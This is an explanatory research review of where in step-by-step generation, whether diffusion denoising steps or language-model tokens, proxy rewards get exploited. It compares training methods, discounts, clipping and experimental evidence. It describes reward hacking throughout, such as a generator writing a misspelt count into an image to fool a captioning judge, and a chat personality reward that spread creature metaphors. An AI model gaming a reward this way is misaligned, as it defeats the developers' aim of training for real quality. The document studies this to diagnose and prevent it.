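# Where in a Sequential Generation Process Proxy Rewards Are Exploited

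## What does it mean to exploit a reward at one stage of generation?

Image generators and language models both build their output in a sequence of steps. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen denoising steps until a picture remains. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After a model has learned from existing pictures or text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rates the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.

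The scoring program captures only part of what its designers want, so its score is a proxy reward. A model can learn to raise that score while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization. Since generation runs in steps, the hacking might concentrate in some of them, such as the last denoising steps, where fine texture settles, or the opening words of a response. Developers could then give those steps less weight in training or leave them out. Whether that helps depends partly on what hacking "at" a step means, and people use the phrase in several different ways.

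### Proxy rewards and gold scores

Early in training, a high proxy reward usually goes with good output. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization then pushes the model toward unusual outputs that the scorer's training data hardly covered, where superficial features determine the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for cases in which increasing the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, while many experimenters also include cases in which quality merely stalls. The discussion below uses the broader definition.

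In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. A second model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to exploit this reward by writing the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and LLaVA took the count from the writing.

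For text, the scorer is often another language model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with judges that were deliberately biased, for example toward particular words or toward answers that praise themselves. After a certain point in training, the proxy reward kept climbing while a version without the bias levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model trained under the word bias scored 44.4, against 47.4 for one trained without it. In two settings, however, no hacking appeared, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was so rare in the model's ordinary writing that it seldom came up in training.

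The clean reward in that experiment is a gold score, a separate measure of quality that shows when the proxy has stopped tracking it. Human ratings are the obvious choice but cost a lot. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a true reward that plays no part in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later declined. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

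gold score = d (α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the trained model has moved from the original (the square root of the KL divergence between their output distributions).

### Generation as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats generation as a chain of decisions that each move the model from one state to the next. For an image generator, Black and colleagues define the state as the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action as the next, slightly cleaner picture. The network predicts the centre of a bell curve and the sampler draws the next picture from it, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate, but the probability of the finished picture is intractable. For language models, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) similarly define the state in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* as the prompt plus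 the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token.

The reward usually arrives once, at the end. In image generation it is zero until the step that produces the finished picture, and in text generation until the token that ends the response. Verifiable rewards, which come from checking a final answer against a known solution or test, mostly arrive at the end too. The main exception is the process reward model, which scores each reasoning step separately (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

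Each stage of text generation produces an identifiable stretch of the finished text, because tokens stay where the model put them. In image generation, each denoising step reworks the whole picture, so no patch of the finished image comes from a single step, although early steps determine global structure and late steps refine details, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

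Here, "early" steps are always the noisy ones at the start of generation, and "late" steps are the nearly clean ones at the end. Papers often number the steps in the opposite direction. Black and colleagues count down from T, at pure noise, to 0, at the finished picture. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, count down from 1 to 0. *DIA* (2026), which concerns diffusion models that choose a robot's actions, numbers the steps upward in the order they occur. The survey by Liu, He and Li puts noise at 0 and the image at 1 in its background section, then later switches to counting down from T. So "large timesteps" means early steps in most of this literature but can also mean late ones.

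### From one score to many steps

Training has to turn a single reward at the end of generation into an adjustment for every step, and the rule for doing this is called credit assignment. It usually uses an advantage, which is how much better an output or a step scored than some baseline.

A policy gradient method raises the probability of sampled steps with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. The simplest version that Black and colleagues use multiplies the gradient of each denoising step's log-probability by the final reward, then sums over all steps. The method uses only the scorer's output, so the scorer can be any program. But it can reinforce only what the model samples, which is consistent with the finding that rare biases in a judge may go unexploited.

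Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used policy gradient method that generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four pictures that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO also clips updates that would change a step's probability too much, which becomes important for the early denoising steps. Flow-GRPO, which brought GRPO to flow-matching image generators (close relatives of diffusion models), gives every step the advantage of the finished picture. If the best picture in the group combines a sensible layout with a garish texture that the scorer happens to reward, the steps that produced the layout and those that produced the texture all get the same advantage of 1.34.

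When the scorer is a neural network, its score has a gradient with respect to the pixels. Reward backpropagation passes that gradient back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. The gradient gives a direction of improvement for each pixel, whereas a policy gradient method uses one number for the whole image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that direct access to the gradient makes these methods more prone to hacking. Truncated backpropagation passes the gradient through only the last few steps.

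Discounts and masks change how much credit each step gets. A discount multiplies the credit by a factor that depends on the step's position. A mask removes chosen steps or tokens from the update, though they still occur during generation.

### Which way a discount leans

In ordinary reinforcement learning a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With a single reward R after N steps, the credit that reaches step t is

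γ^(N − t) × R.

With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, the first step gets 0.9^9, or about 0.39, of the reward, the fifth gets about 0.59, and the last gets all of it. The last three steps have about 42 percent of the total weight and the first three about 20 percent. With fifty steps, the number Black and colleagues use, the first step would get about 0.6 percent of the reward.

Ordinary discounting of a final reward therefore gives late steps more weight, because the discount is counted backward from the reward. If late steps are where hacking happens, this weighting makes the hacking worse. A scheme meant to protect against late-step hacking has to reverse it, giving the first step a weight of 1 and the last step the smallest weight. If the discount is instead counted from the start of the sequence, a single final reward shrinks by the same amount for every step, so no step is favoured.

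Methods differ in whether they give early denoising steps less weight or more. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), a method for robot control, multiplies the advantage by γ^k, where γ is below 1 and k is larger for noisier steps, so early steps count for less. It can also effectively mask the early steps by having a frozen copy of the original network perform them and training only the last few, which saved time and memory without loss of final performance. Its rewards were for things like completing a manipulation task, so the results have little bearing on the hacking of a learned image scorer. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, weight step t by γ^t, also with γ below 1, but count t from the first denoising step, which emphasizes the early steps. They reasoned that people first check a picture's shapes and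 its match with the prompt, and look at finer details afterwards.

Language-model training commonly sets the discount to 1, as *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) notes, but a second factor, λ, can still make a token's credit depend on its position. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, trains a value model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. It credits each token with a blend of the actual reward and later changes in the prediction. When λ is below 1, the weight on the actual reward is multiplied by λ for each token between the credited token and the end. At the usual setting of 0.95, that weight is about 0.6 percent for a token 100 places before the end.

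The derivation in *TPPO* (2026) shows that a smaller λ puts more weight on nearby changes in predicted reward as the distant reward fades. This is not quite the same as a discount, because an early token can still get proper credit if the value model is accurate, though often it isn't. Yuan and colleagues found that a value model initialized from a reward model gave early tokens too much credit, and the language model's responses became much shorter. The reward came from a rule-based answer checker that was unlikely to score short responses higher. Faulty credit assignment can therefore change a model's behaviour at particular positions even when nothing is wrong with the reward, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

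### Four meanings of "where"

One way to locate the hacking is to name the feature of the output that the reward misjudges, which in the turtle example is writing inside the picture. Hong and colleagues catalogued such features for several image rewards. A reward model of human preferences led to over-saturated colours, and an object detector led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried also let through duplicated limbs and distorted objects. In language models, the feature can be a figure of speech. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and that the metaphors spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* confirms that the company removed the signal.

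We can't assume that faults in colour arise in late steps and faults in limbs in early ones. Janus-Pro, the generator in Hong and colleagues' experiments, produced over-saturated colours even though it generates images token by token and has no denoising steps. Such features show what is wrong with the reward, but finding which part of the process produced them requires an experiment.

"Where" can also refer to the steps that receive the training update. In the turtle example, all fifty denoising steps received it. The updates can differ in size even when every step has the same advantage, as in Flow-GRPO. Wang and colleagues found that its gradients varied about twentyfold in size across steps, growing as the noise level fell.

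The steps at which the trained model departs from the original may be different again. A diffusion model normally uses one network for all its steps, so an update computed at late steps changes weights that the early steps also use. (The frozen copy in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* prevents this.) An experimenter can look for departures by comparing the two models' estimates of the finished picture, which can be derived from the network's output at any step. Wang and colleagues did this for a hacked model and its original and saw differences at every stage. The hacked model's early estimates had overly simple, uniform layouts, and its late ones kept residual noise and artifacts. Some of the late difference could come from the early steps, since each step starts from the previous step's output. Giving both models the same half-finished picture would show how much of the difference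 arises in the late steps themselves.

Reward hacking may become visible only well after the model has committed to it. The misspelt caption is obvious in the finished turtle picture, but in the intermediate guesses it might become legible only at a late step, long after the model had left an empty space for it. Similarly, the first sentence of a response may commit a language model to a trick that a reader can recognize only several paragraphs later. The point at which hacking becomes visible limits how early a monitor could step in, but it is weak evidence of when the model took the decisive step.

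Researchers often use evidence about one of these meanings to support claims about another. For example, if training only the late denoising steps produces images with garish textures, that doesn't show that reward hacking occurs in the late steps when a model is trained on all of them.

### Comparing methods at the same proxy score

Suppose one method reaches a proxy score of 0.95 with damaged pictures, and a second method, after the same number of updates, reaches 0.80 with good ones. The second method may protect quality, or it may just be slower. The first method's pictures might have looked just as good when its score passed 0.80. These two explanations are especially easy to confuse with masks and discounts, which can slow learning because they remove or shrink part of the update. A fair comparison uses the gold scores of both methods at the same proxy score.

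Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved, to compare different methods. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL both to improve and to over-optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and then reached a higher gold peak. Comparing methods at a single proxy score can therefore mislead, so whole curves are better where they exist.

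The choice of measure affects how well the most common remedy, a KL penalty, appears to work. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early, with no measurable gain in gold score at a given KL, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that, with a suitable penalty, an image generator reached the same high reward as without one and kept its image quality, though training took longer. This comparison, made at equal proxy score, is decent evidence that a penalty can do more than slow training, at least in that setting.

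Wang and colleagues also report results at closely matched proxy scores. Their method, GRPO-Guard, evens out Flow-GRPO's updates across the denoising steps. The gold average in the table below combines three other reward models (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), scaled so that the original model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scores 1.

| Proxy reward | Proxy score: Flow-GRPO | Proxy score: GRPO-Guard | Gold average: Flow-GRPO | Gold average: GRPO-Guard |
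|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (object counts, colours, positions) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The text-rendering row is the most informative. At almost the same accuracy, one method lost 12 percent of the gold score and the other lost 1 percent. The PickScore row is harder to interpret. Both methods scored above the original model, but the Flow-GRPO pictures had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds, which the gold score did not reflect.

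Hong and colleagues provide a likely reason. They assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one with visible artifacts and one without, and checked which picture each reward model scored higher. Counting ties as half, HPSv2 favoured the clean picture 53 percent of the time, UnifiedReward 65 percent and ImageReward 68 percent, where guessing would give 50. Wang and colleagues average these same three models to get their gold score. A gold score built from reward models can miss the same flaws as the proxy, so an equal-proxy comparison is more convincing when people have also looked at the pictures. Wang and colleagues had human evaluators compare 100 pairs on each of the GenEval and text-rendering tasks, and the evaluators clearly preferred GRPO-Guard on image quality.

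## Does training only the last denoising steps make reward hacking worse?

The first methods that trained image generators by reward backpropagation sent the gradient through only the last few denoising steps. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this restriction makes reward hacking worse. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that training on late steps alone can make pictures too smooth or too saturated when the reward model scores such pictures higher. Other results, including some from the same paper, suggest that the choice of reward matters more than the choice of steps.

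### Why reward backpropagation began with late steps

Passing a gradient back through a denoising step requires that step's intermediate results. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that training Stable Diffusion on one picture takes about 20 gigabytes of memory for a single step, or about a terabyte for all fifty. They halved the total by training small matrices added to the network (LoRA) instead of the network itself, then cut it to 15 gigabytes by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest.

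Long chains also make the gradient unstable, because each step further back multiplies it by another matrix. If each step enlarged the gradient by 20 percent, fifty steps would make it about 9,000 times larger. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) found that gradients exploded when backpropagated through more steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Capping the gradient's size helped, but long chains still trained less well than short ones.

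One way to avoid a long chain is to stop partway and score the network's estimate of the finished picture, so the gradient crosses only one step. But estimates from very noisy pictures are poor. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored the estimates at each of 40 steps. Every picture scored low up to step 15. Good pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the reward model's scores generally separated good results from bad ones only after about step 30.

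Xu and colleagues therefore built their training method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), around the last ten steps. ReFL runs the generator without gradients up to a random step between 30 and 40, estimates the finished picture directly from that step, and adjusts the network to raise the estimate's score. The step is random because training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results. To slow overfitting, they also kept some of the generator's original training objective.

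Clark and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), scores the finished picture instead of an estimate of it. The full version backpropagates through all 50 steps, and DRaFT-K through only the last K. DRaFT-LV uses only the last step. To get a less erratic gradient, it makes copies of the finished picture, adds a little fresh noise to each, cleans them with the network, and scores them. With two copies, training was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, for about 10 percent more computation. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Clark and colleagues got good results from the last step alone.

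Prabhudesai and colleagues found that within two epochs of training, backpropagating through all fifty steps made the model produce the same picture for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, instead backpropagates through a random number of final steps, between 0 and 50. Early steps sometimes receive a gradient, but less often than late ones. A step ten places from the end receives one about 80 percent of the time, and a step forty places from the end about 20 percent of the time.

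The two groups got the highest reward with different choices of K. On HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences, Clark and colleagues' models scored 0.347 with K = 1, 0.350 with K = 5 and 0.303 with K = 50, compared with 0.270 for the original model. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who report the same reward on a scale ten times larger, got 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with random K.

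HPSv2 was also the training reward, so these are proxy scores. If late-step training raises them faster, as Clark and colleagues found, it may also over-optimize more in the same number of updates.

Late-step training is still used for large generators. *ImageReFL* (2025) gives the last ten of 40 steps as ReFL's typical range. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for depicting particular subjects, uses single-step ReFL and cites its low memory use and stability. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes a drawback of DRaFT-K, which is that the reward does not guide the steps before the last K.

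### How late-step training could encourage hacking

Late denoising steps mostly control a picture's surface appearance. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the added weights of an AlignProp-trained model for ten steps at a time, and found that the early ranges mainly affected content and the late ranges fine detail. *Flash-DMD* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in few-step generators, where colour tones also settle late.

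Common reward models have biases in just these features. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images, and ImageReward to images with overexposed regions. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. By the last few steps the layout is largely fixed, so the gradient can do little to improve the composition, but it can still raise the score by shifting colours or smoothing skin.

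This argument is weakened by the fact that the same network performs every step, so training on late steps can also change what the model does in early ones. Clark and colleagues trained a model through the last step only, then generated pictures using the trained weights for part of the process and the original weights for the rest. The trained weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially. Using them only at the start of generation also had a visible effect. Training on the last step had therefore changed the model's behaviour throughout, including in steps that settle the layout.

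The damage also went beyond surface detail. When Clark and colleagues trained for a high aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first, but the models eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they backpropagated through every step, so this kind of failure isn't evidence against late-step training in particular.

ReFL and DRaFT differ from policy gradient methods not only in which steps they train but also in using the reward's gradient, which carries a higher risk of hacking according to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025). If they show more reward hacking, the cause could therefore be the gradient and not the choice of steps. Separating the two explanations requires using the same method to backpropagate into early steps and into late steps.

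### Reaching the early steps with known noise

Shen and colleagues developed such a method, which they call Direct-Align. It starts with a finished picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = α x₀ + σ ε,

where α and σ are the weights of the picture and the noise. Since Direct-Align chose the noise itself, it can subtract it again and get the exact picture back:

x₀ = (x_t − σ ε) / α.

This calculation doesn't involve the network, so by itself it offers nothing to train. Direct-Align therefore lets the network predict a small portion of the noise, with weight Δσ, and uses the known noise for the rest:

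estimate = (x_t − Δσ ε̂ − (σ − Δσ) ε) / α,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. The reward model scores this estimate, and its gradient flows back through ε̂ into the network's weights.

Suppose a noisy picture has σ = 0.95 and α = 0.05. An ordinary one-step estimate multiplies the error in the predicted noise by 0.95/0.05, or 19. With Δσ = 0.025, one of the values Shen and colleagues show, Direct-Align multiplies the error by only 0.5. In their examples, it recovered a picture's coarse structure within the first 5 percent of denoising. At 25 percent, the result was nearly indistinguishable from the original.

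This accuracy comes from starting with an existing picture. Because most of the estimate comes from that picture, training on the reward can change the layout slightly but can't explore a completely different one. Early-step training with Direct-Align may therefore offer fewer chances to exploit layout than a policy gradient method, which generates each picture from pure noise.

### Training on early, late or all noise levels

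Shen and colleagues used Direct-Align to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev to score well on PickScore. They trained one model on the first 25 percent of noise levels (the noisiest), another on the last 25 percent, and a third on all of them. Direct-Align normally gives late steps less weight, but they turned this off.

They then generated images for 200 random prompts and showed annotators the three models' results together. The annotators checked whether any looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, and marked the worst one as hacked. Training only on late steps significantly increased the hacking rate, which Shen and colleagues think is likely due to PickScore's preference for smooth images. The model trained on all noise levels, including the late ones, still had a considerable hacking rate.

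This is a much cleaner test than comparing ReFL with another method. The generator, reward and training method were the same, and people judged the pictures. It is good evidence that training on late steps alone produces more of the surface faults the annotators looked for.

It is weaker evidence about reward hacking as a whole. The question favoured early-step training because it covered saturation, smoothness and missing detail, which are all features that late steps control. An extra limb or a repetitive layout would hardly have counted, even if the early-trained model had learned to exploit the reward by producing them.

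Marking only the worst picture also makes the hacking rate a relative measure, so it can show which model was worst but not by how much. If the late-trained model's pictures were always slightly smoother than the other two models', they would receive every mark, even if all three models had hacked the reward to nearly the same degree.

The models may also have reached different PickScores, since the paper doesn't describe matching them on this proxy. And if each model had the same number of updates, spread evenly over its noise levels, the late-only model received four times as many late-step updates as the full-range model. It may have looked worse because it trained more on late steps rather than because it skipped the early ones. Comparing the two models at the same PickScore would help separate these explanations, as would training the full-range model four times as long.

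### The larger effect of changing the reward

Shen and colleagues' main comparison used a different reward, HPSv2.1, and more careful ratings. For 500 prompts, five annotators rated each picture on a four-level scale from "Fail" to "Excellent". The realism criteria covered deformed objects and incorrect text as well as oily surfaces, excessive saturation and overly simple textures, so this comparison could detect more kinds of damage than the previous one.

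It also included Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), which builds on Direct-Align but changes the reward. HPSv2.1 measures how well a picture fits a text. SRPO scores each picture with two versions of its prompt, one with a desired phrase added and one with an undesired phrase, and rewards the difference:

reward = score(picture, desired prompt) − score(picture, undesired prompt).

If HPSv2.1 adds 0.02 to the score of any reddish picture, whatever the prompt, that bonus appears in both terms and cancels out. Developers sometimes instead combine reward models with opposite biases, such as one that favours dark pictures and one that favours saturated ones. Shen and colleagues argue that this only trades one bias against another. SRPO also applies its penalty and its reward at different noise levels, using a version of the calculation that adds noise.

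The table shows the main results. The paper defines Direct-Align as including both early-step training and the discount on late steps, and SRPO adds the relative reward and the reversed penalty.

| Model | Steps trained | Reward | HPSv2.1 score | Realism rated excellent | Overall quality rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (original) | None | None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | One late step at a time | HPSv2.1 | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
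| DRaFT-LV | Last step | HPSv2.1 | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Direct-Align | Early and late | HPSv2.1 | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | Early and late | Relative HPSv2.1 | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

If restricting training to late steps were the main cause of reward hacking, Direct-Align should have done better than DRaFT-LV. Its proxy score was slightly lower, but so was its realism rating, at 5.9 percent against 8.3. With 500 prompts, a gap of that size could be chance, but there is no sign of the expected improvement. Shen and colleagues attribute Direct-Align's loss of realism to reward hacking. Direct-Align scored higher than DRaFT-LV on PickScore and ImageReward, which it hadn't trained on, even though annotators rated it lower.

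The jump to 38.9 percent came with the changed reward. SRPO's HPSv2.1 score was the same as the original model's, so SRPO optimized a different target rather than raising the old proxy without damage. Shen and colleagues also measured how much higher HPSv2.1 rated each picture as a "Realistic photo" than as a "CG Render". The gap rose from 0.463 to 0.505 under SRPO and fell to 0.448 under Direct-Align. Since SRPO trains on a contrast of this kind, some of its gain in realism presumably came from rewarding realism directly, and not only from cancelling the old biases.

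The comparison also included DanceGRPO, a policy gradient method. Only 5.3 percent of its pictures were rated excellent for realism, and its pictures often had glossy surfaces and pronounced highlights along edges. These surface faults can therefore occur without reward backpropagation.

The table doesn't include a model that used the relative reward but trained only on late steps. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues removed early-step training from their method, which left a reward calculation much like ReFL's. Realism fell, and the pictures became more prone to oversaturation and artifacts. This suggests that the early steps contribute something, though here too the paper doesn't describe a comparison at equal proxy scores.

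### Truncation length

Experiments that vary how many denoising steps the gradient passes through also seem to address the question, since using fewer steps confines training to the later ones. In *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic reward and found that backpropagating through only a few steps led to collapse. The collapse got worse as the number of steps fell, and images could degenerate into pure noise.

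The proxy score fell too, so this collapse wasn't reward hacking. Ren and colleagues attribute it to a bias in the gradient, because leaving out the early steps can produce an update that doesn't raise the reward. This is plausible, since Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through the last step was nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps. But when they trained the same generator for an aesthetic score through the last step alone, the score rose quickly. Truncation evidently doesn't always cause collapse, and details of the training setup may explain the different outcomes.

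*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains video generators with a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images and video), which answers questions about each video. The answers provide a differentiable reward, which the method backpropagates through the last K of 25 denoising steps. The table gives results on VBench-2.0, a set of video quality tests not used in training. The original generator scored 52.99.

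| Steps in backpropagation (K) | VBench-2.0 score | Peak memory per processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| 2 | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| 3 | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| 4 | 55.38 | 75 GB |

Repeated runs of the K = 4 setting had a standard deviation of 0.26, so training through the last step alone made no measurable difference, while four steps clearly helped. Because VBench-2.0 is separate from the reward, its scores are more informative than the proxy scores from DRaFT and AlignProp, but they measure performance rather than hacking. Without the proxy score for each K, we can't tell whether the models with small K exploited the reward or just learned less from it. All four settings train only within the last 16 percent of the steps, so we can't tell what training the early ones would add.

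The same experiments also compare two rewards, which provides better evidence about hacking. With VideoAlign, a learned video reward model, VBench-2.0 scores rose at first and then gradually declined, and the best checkpoint came at 500 updates. With *Diffusion-DRF*'s question-based reward, the generator kept improving for longer and the best checkpoint came at 1,500 updates, although training also collapsed after about 3,000. Both methods backpropagated through only the last few steps, so that restriction can't explain why one began to fail much sooner.

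Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with ReFL in a human study, using HPSv2 as the reward. People preferred AlignProp's pictures for quality 71 percent of the time and for agreement with the prompt 65 percent. This is consistent with a benefit from training earlier denoising steps. However, ReFL also scores an estimate of the finished picture instead of the picture itself, and the study didn't compare the methods at equal proxy scores.

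### Steep rewards as a rival explanation

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trace hacking to the shape of the reward instead of the choice of steps. They compare it to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give a confident wrong answer. A reward model may similarly give a much higher score to a picture after a change that people would barely notice. Kim and Sim define a reward's sharpness as the average of

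r(x) − the lowest value of r(x + δ),

where r(x) is the score of picture x and δ is any change below a set size. A large value means that small changes can make the score drop steeply.

In a DRaFT training run on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with scores from two other reward models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Sharpness and quality can both drift during training, so the correlations alone don't show that one causes the other.

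Their intervention is stronger evidence. They change the generated picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score, then use the gradient at the changed picture instead of the original. They make a similar small change to the generator's weights. This flattening favours pictures whose close neighbours also score well, and it works with any choice of steps. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one of their two sets of prompts.

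| Training method | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with flattening | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp is the only method here whose gradient reaches the early steps, and the only one whose PickScore fell below the original model's. ReFL trained only on late steps and improved all three scores by far the most. Kim and Sim used each method's usual training length, so their results aren't a fair ranking. The results also contradict Prabhudesai and colleagues' human study, in which participants preferred AlignProp. But they show that late-step training can raise the proxy score well above the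 original model's without lowering the other two scores.

Flattening raised all three scores for every method without changing which steps each method trained. Clark and colleagues had earlier found another remedy that treats all steps alike. They multiplied the trained LoRA weights by a constant below 1, which moves the model partway back toward the original. For a model trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, this worked better than stopping training early or adding a KL penalty.

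Most of this evidence relies on PickScore and ImageReward for evaluation, and both can miss the same flaws the proxy misses. Kim and Sim also ran a human study, with only 17 evaluators. It favoured their method, but they regard it only as supporting evidence.

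## Are rewards also exploited in the early denoising steps?

Policy gradient methods such as Flow-GRPO usually train every denoising step, so reward hacking isn't necessarily confined to the late ones. *GRPO-Guard* traces the hacking to a safeguard that fails throughout generation, including in the noisiest steps. The paper provides good evidence that the safeguard fails and that hacked models lose layout as well as fine detail. It is harder to establish whether training on the early steps causes the loss of layout, because an update at any step changes weights that all the steps share.

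### How clipping should limit an update

GRPO generates a batch of pictures and then makes several updates from it. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The importance ratio measures how much the model has changed since then. For each denoising step in each picture, it is

r = probability of the step under the updated model / probability under the old model.

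A ratio of 1.05 means that the updates have made the step 5 percent more likely.

Clipping uses this ratio to stop the model from moving too far on the basis of one batch. Training maximizes the smaller of

r × A and clip(r) × A,

where A is the picture's advantage and clip(r) is r restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For a picture with an advantage of 1.34, raising r improves the objective until r reaches 1 + ε. Beyond that point the second quantity stops growing, so the gradient is zero and the picture no longer pushes the model. For a picture with a negative advantage, the gradient disappears once r drops below 1 − ε.

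The upper limit matters more for reward hacking, because a picture that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the reward has a positive advantage, and the upper limit should stop training from making it ever more likely. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.2 as a typical ε. Wang and colleagues used 0.0001 in their Flow-GRPO runs, which allows only ratios between 0.9999 and 1.0001.

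### Why the ratio drifts below 1

Suppose that, at a given denoising step, the bell curve from which the old model draws the next picture has its centre at m and a standard deviation of s, which is the step's noise. The old model drew x = m + sz, where z is a standard random number, and the updates have since moved the centre by d. The logarithm of the importance ratio is then

log r = [(x − m)² − (x − m − d)²] / 2s² = dz/s − d²/(2s²).

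Since z averages zero, the mean of log r is −d²/(2s²). Its standard deviation is d/s. The mean is negative whichever way the centre moved, because the old model generated the picture, so on average the picture fits the old curve better than the new one.

The size of this effect depends on the step. If the centre moves by 0.01 at a late step with noise of 0.1, log r has a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At an early step with noise of 0.5, the same movement gives a mean of −0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.02. So a single clipping range can't suit both steps.

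Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the average ratio is below 1 and that positive updates therefore escape the upper limit, but the derivation alone doesn't show that. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) prove in *λ-Controlled GRPO* that the average ratio is exactly 1, and that only the ratio's median and the mean of its logarithm show the shift. In the late-step example, the median is 0.995 and about 48 percent of ratios would still exceed 1, so the shift would hardly disable the upper limit.

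The shift becomes serious because the training code averages log r over the thousands of numbers in a noisy picture instead of summing it. Averaging leaves the mean unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation. With 10,000 numbers that each shift as in the example, the late step has a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so a ratio above 1 would practically never occur. The early step would have a mean of −0.0002 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, so about one ratio in six would exceed 1. By this arithmetic, the bias toward low ratios is worst in the late steps.

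Wang, Priye and colleagues checked the prediction on a very small test model. The formula predicted a mean log-ratio of −0.0027 at the last denoising step, and they measured the same value. The standard deviation was about 0.0009, so the mean was about three standard deviations below zero.

### Little clipping early, large gradients late

Wang and colleagues recorded how often Flow-GRPO's ratios crossed each limit. No ratio exceeded the upper limit at any denoising step, while many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step. The safeguard therefore never limited over-confident updates toward high-scoring pictures, only updates away from low-scoring ones at the end of generation.

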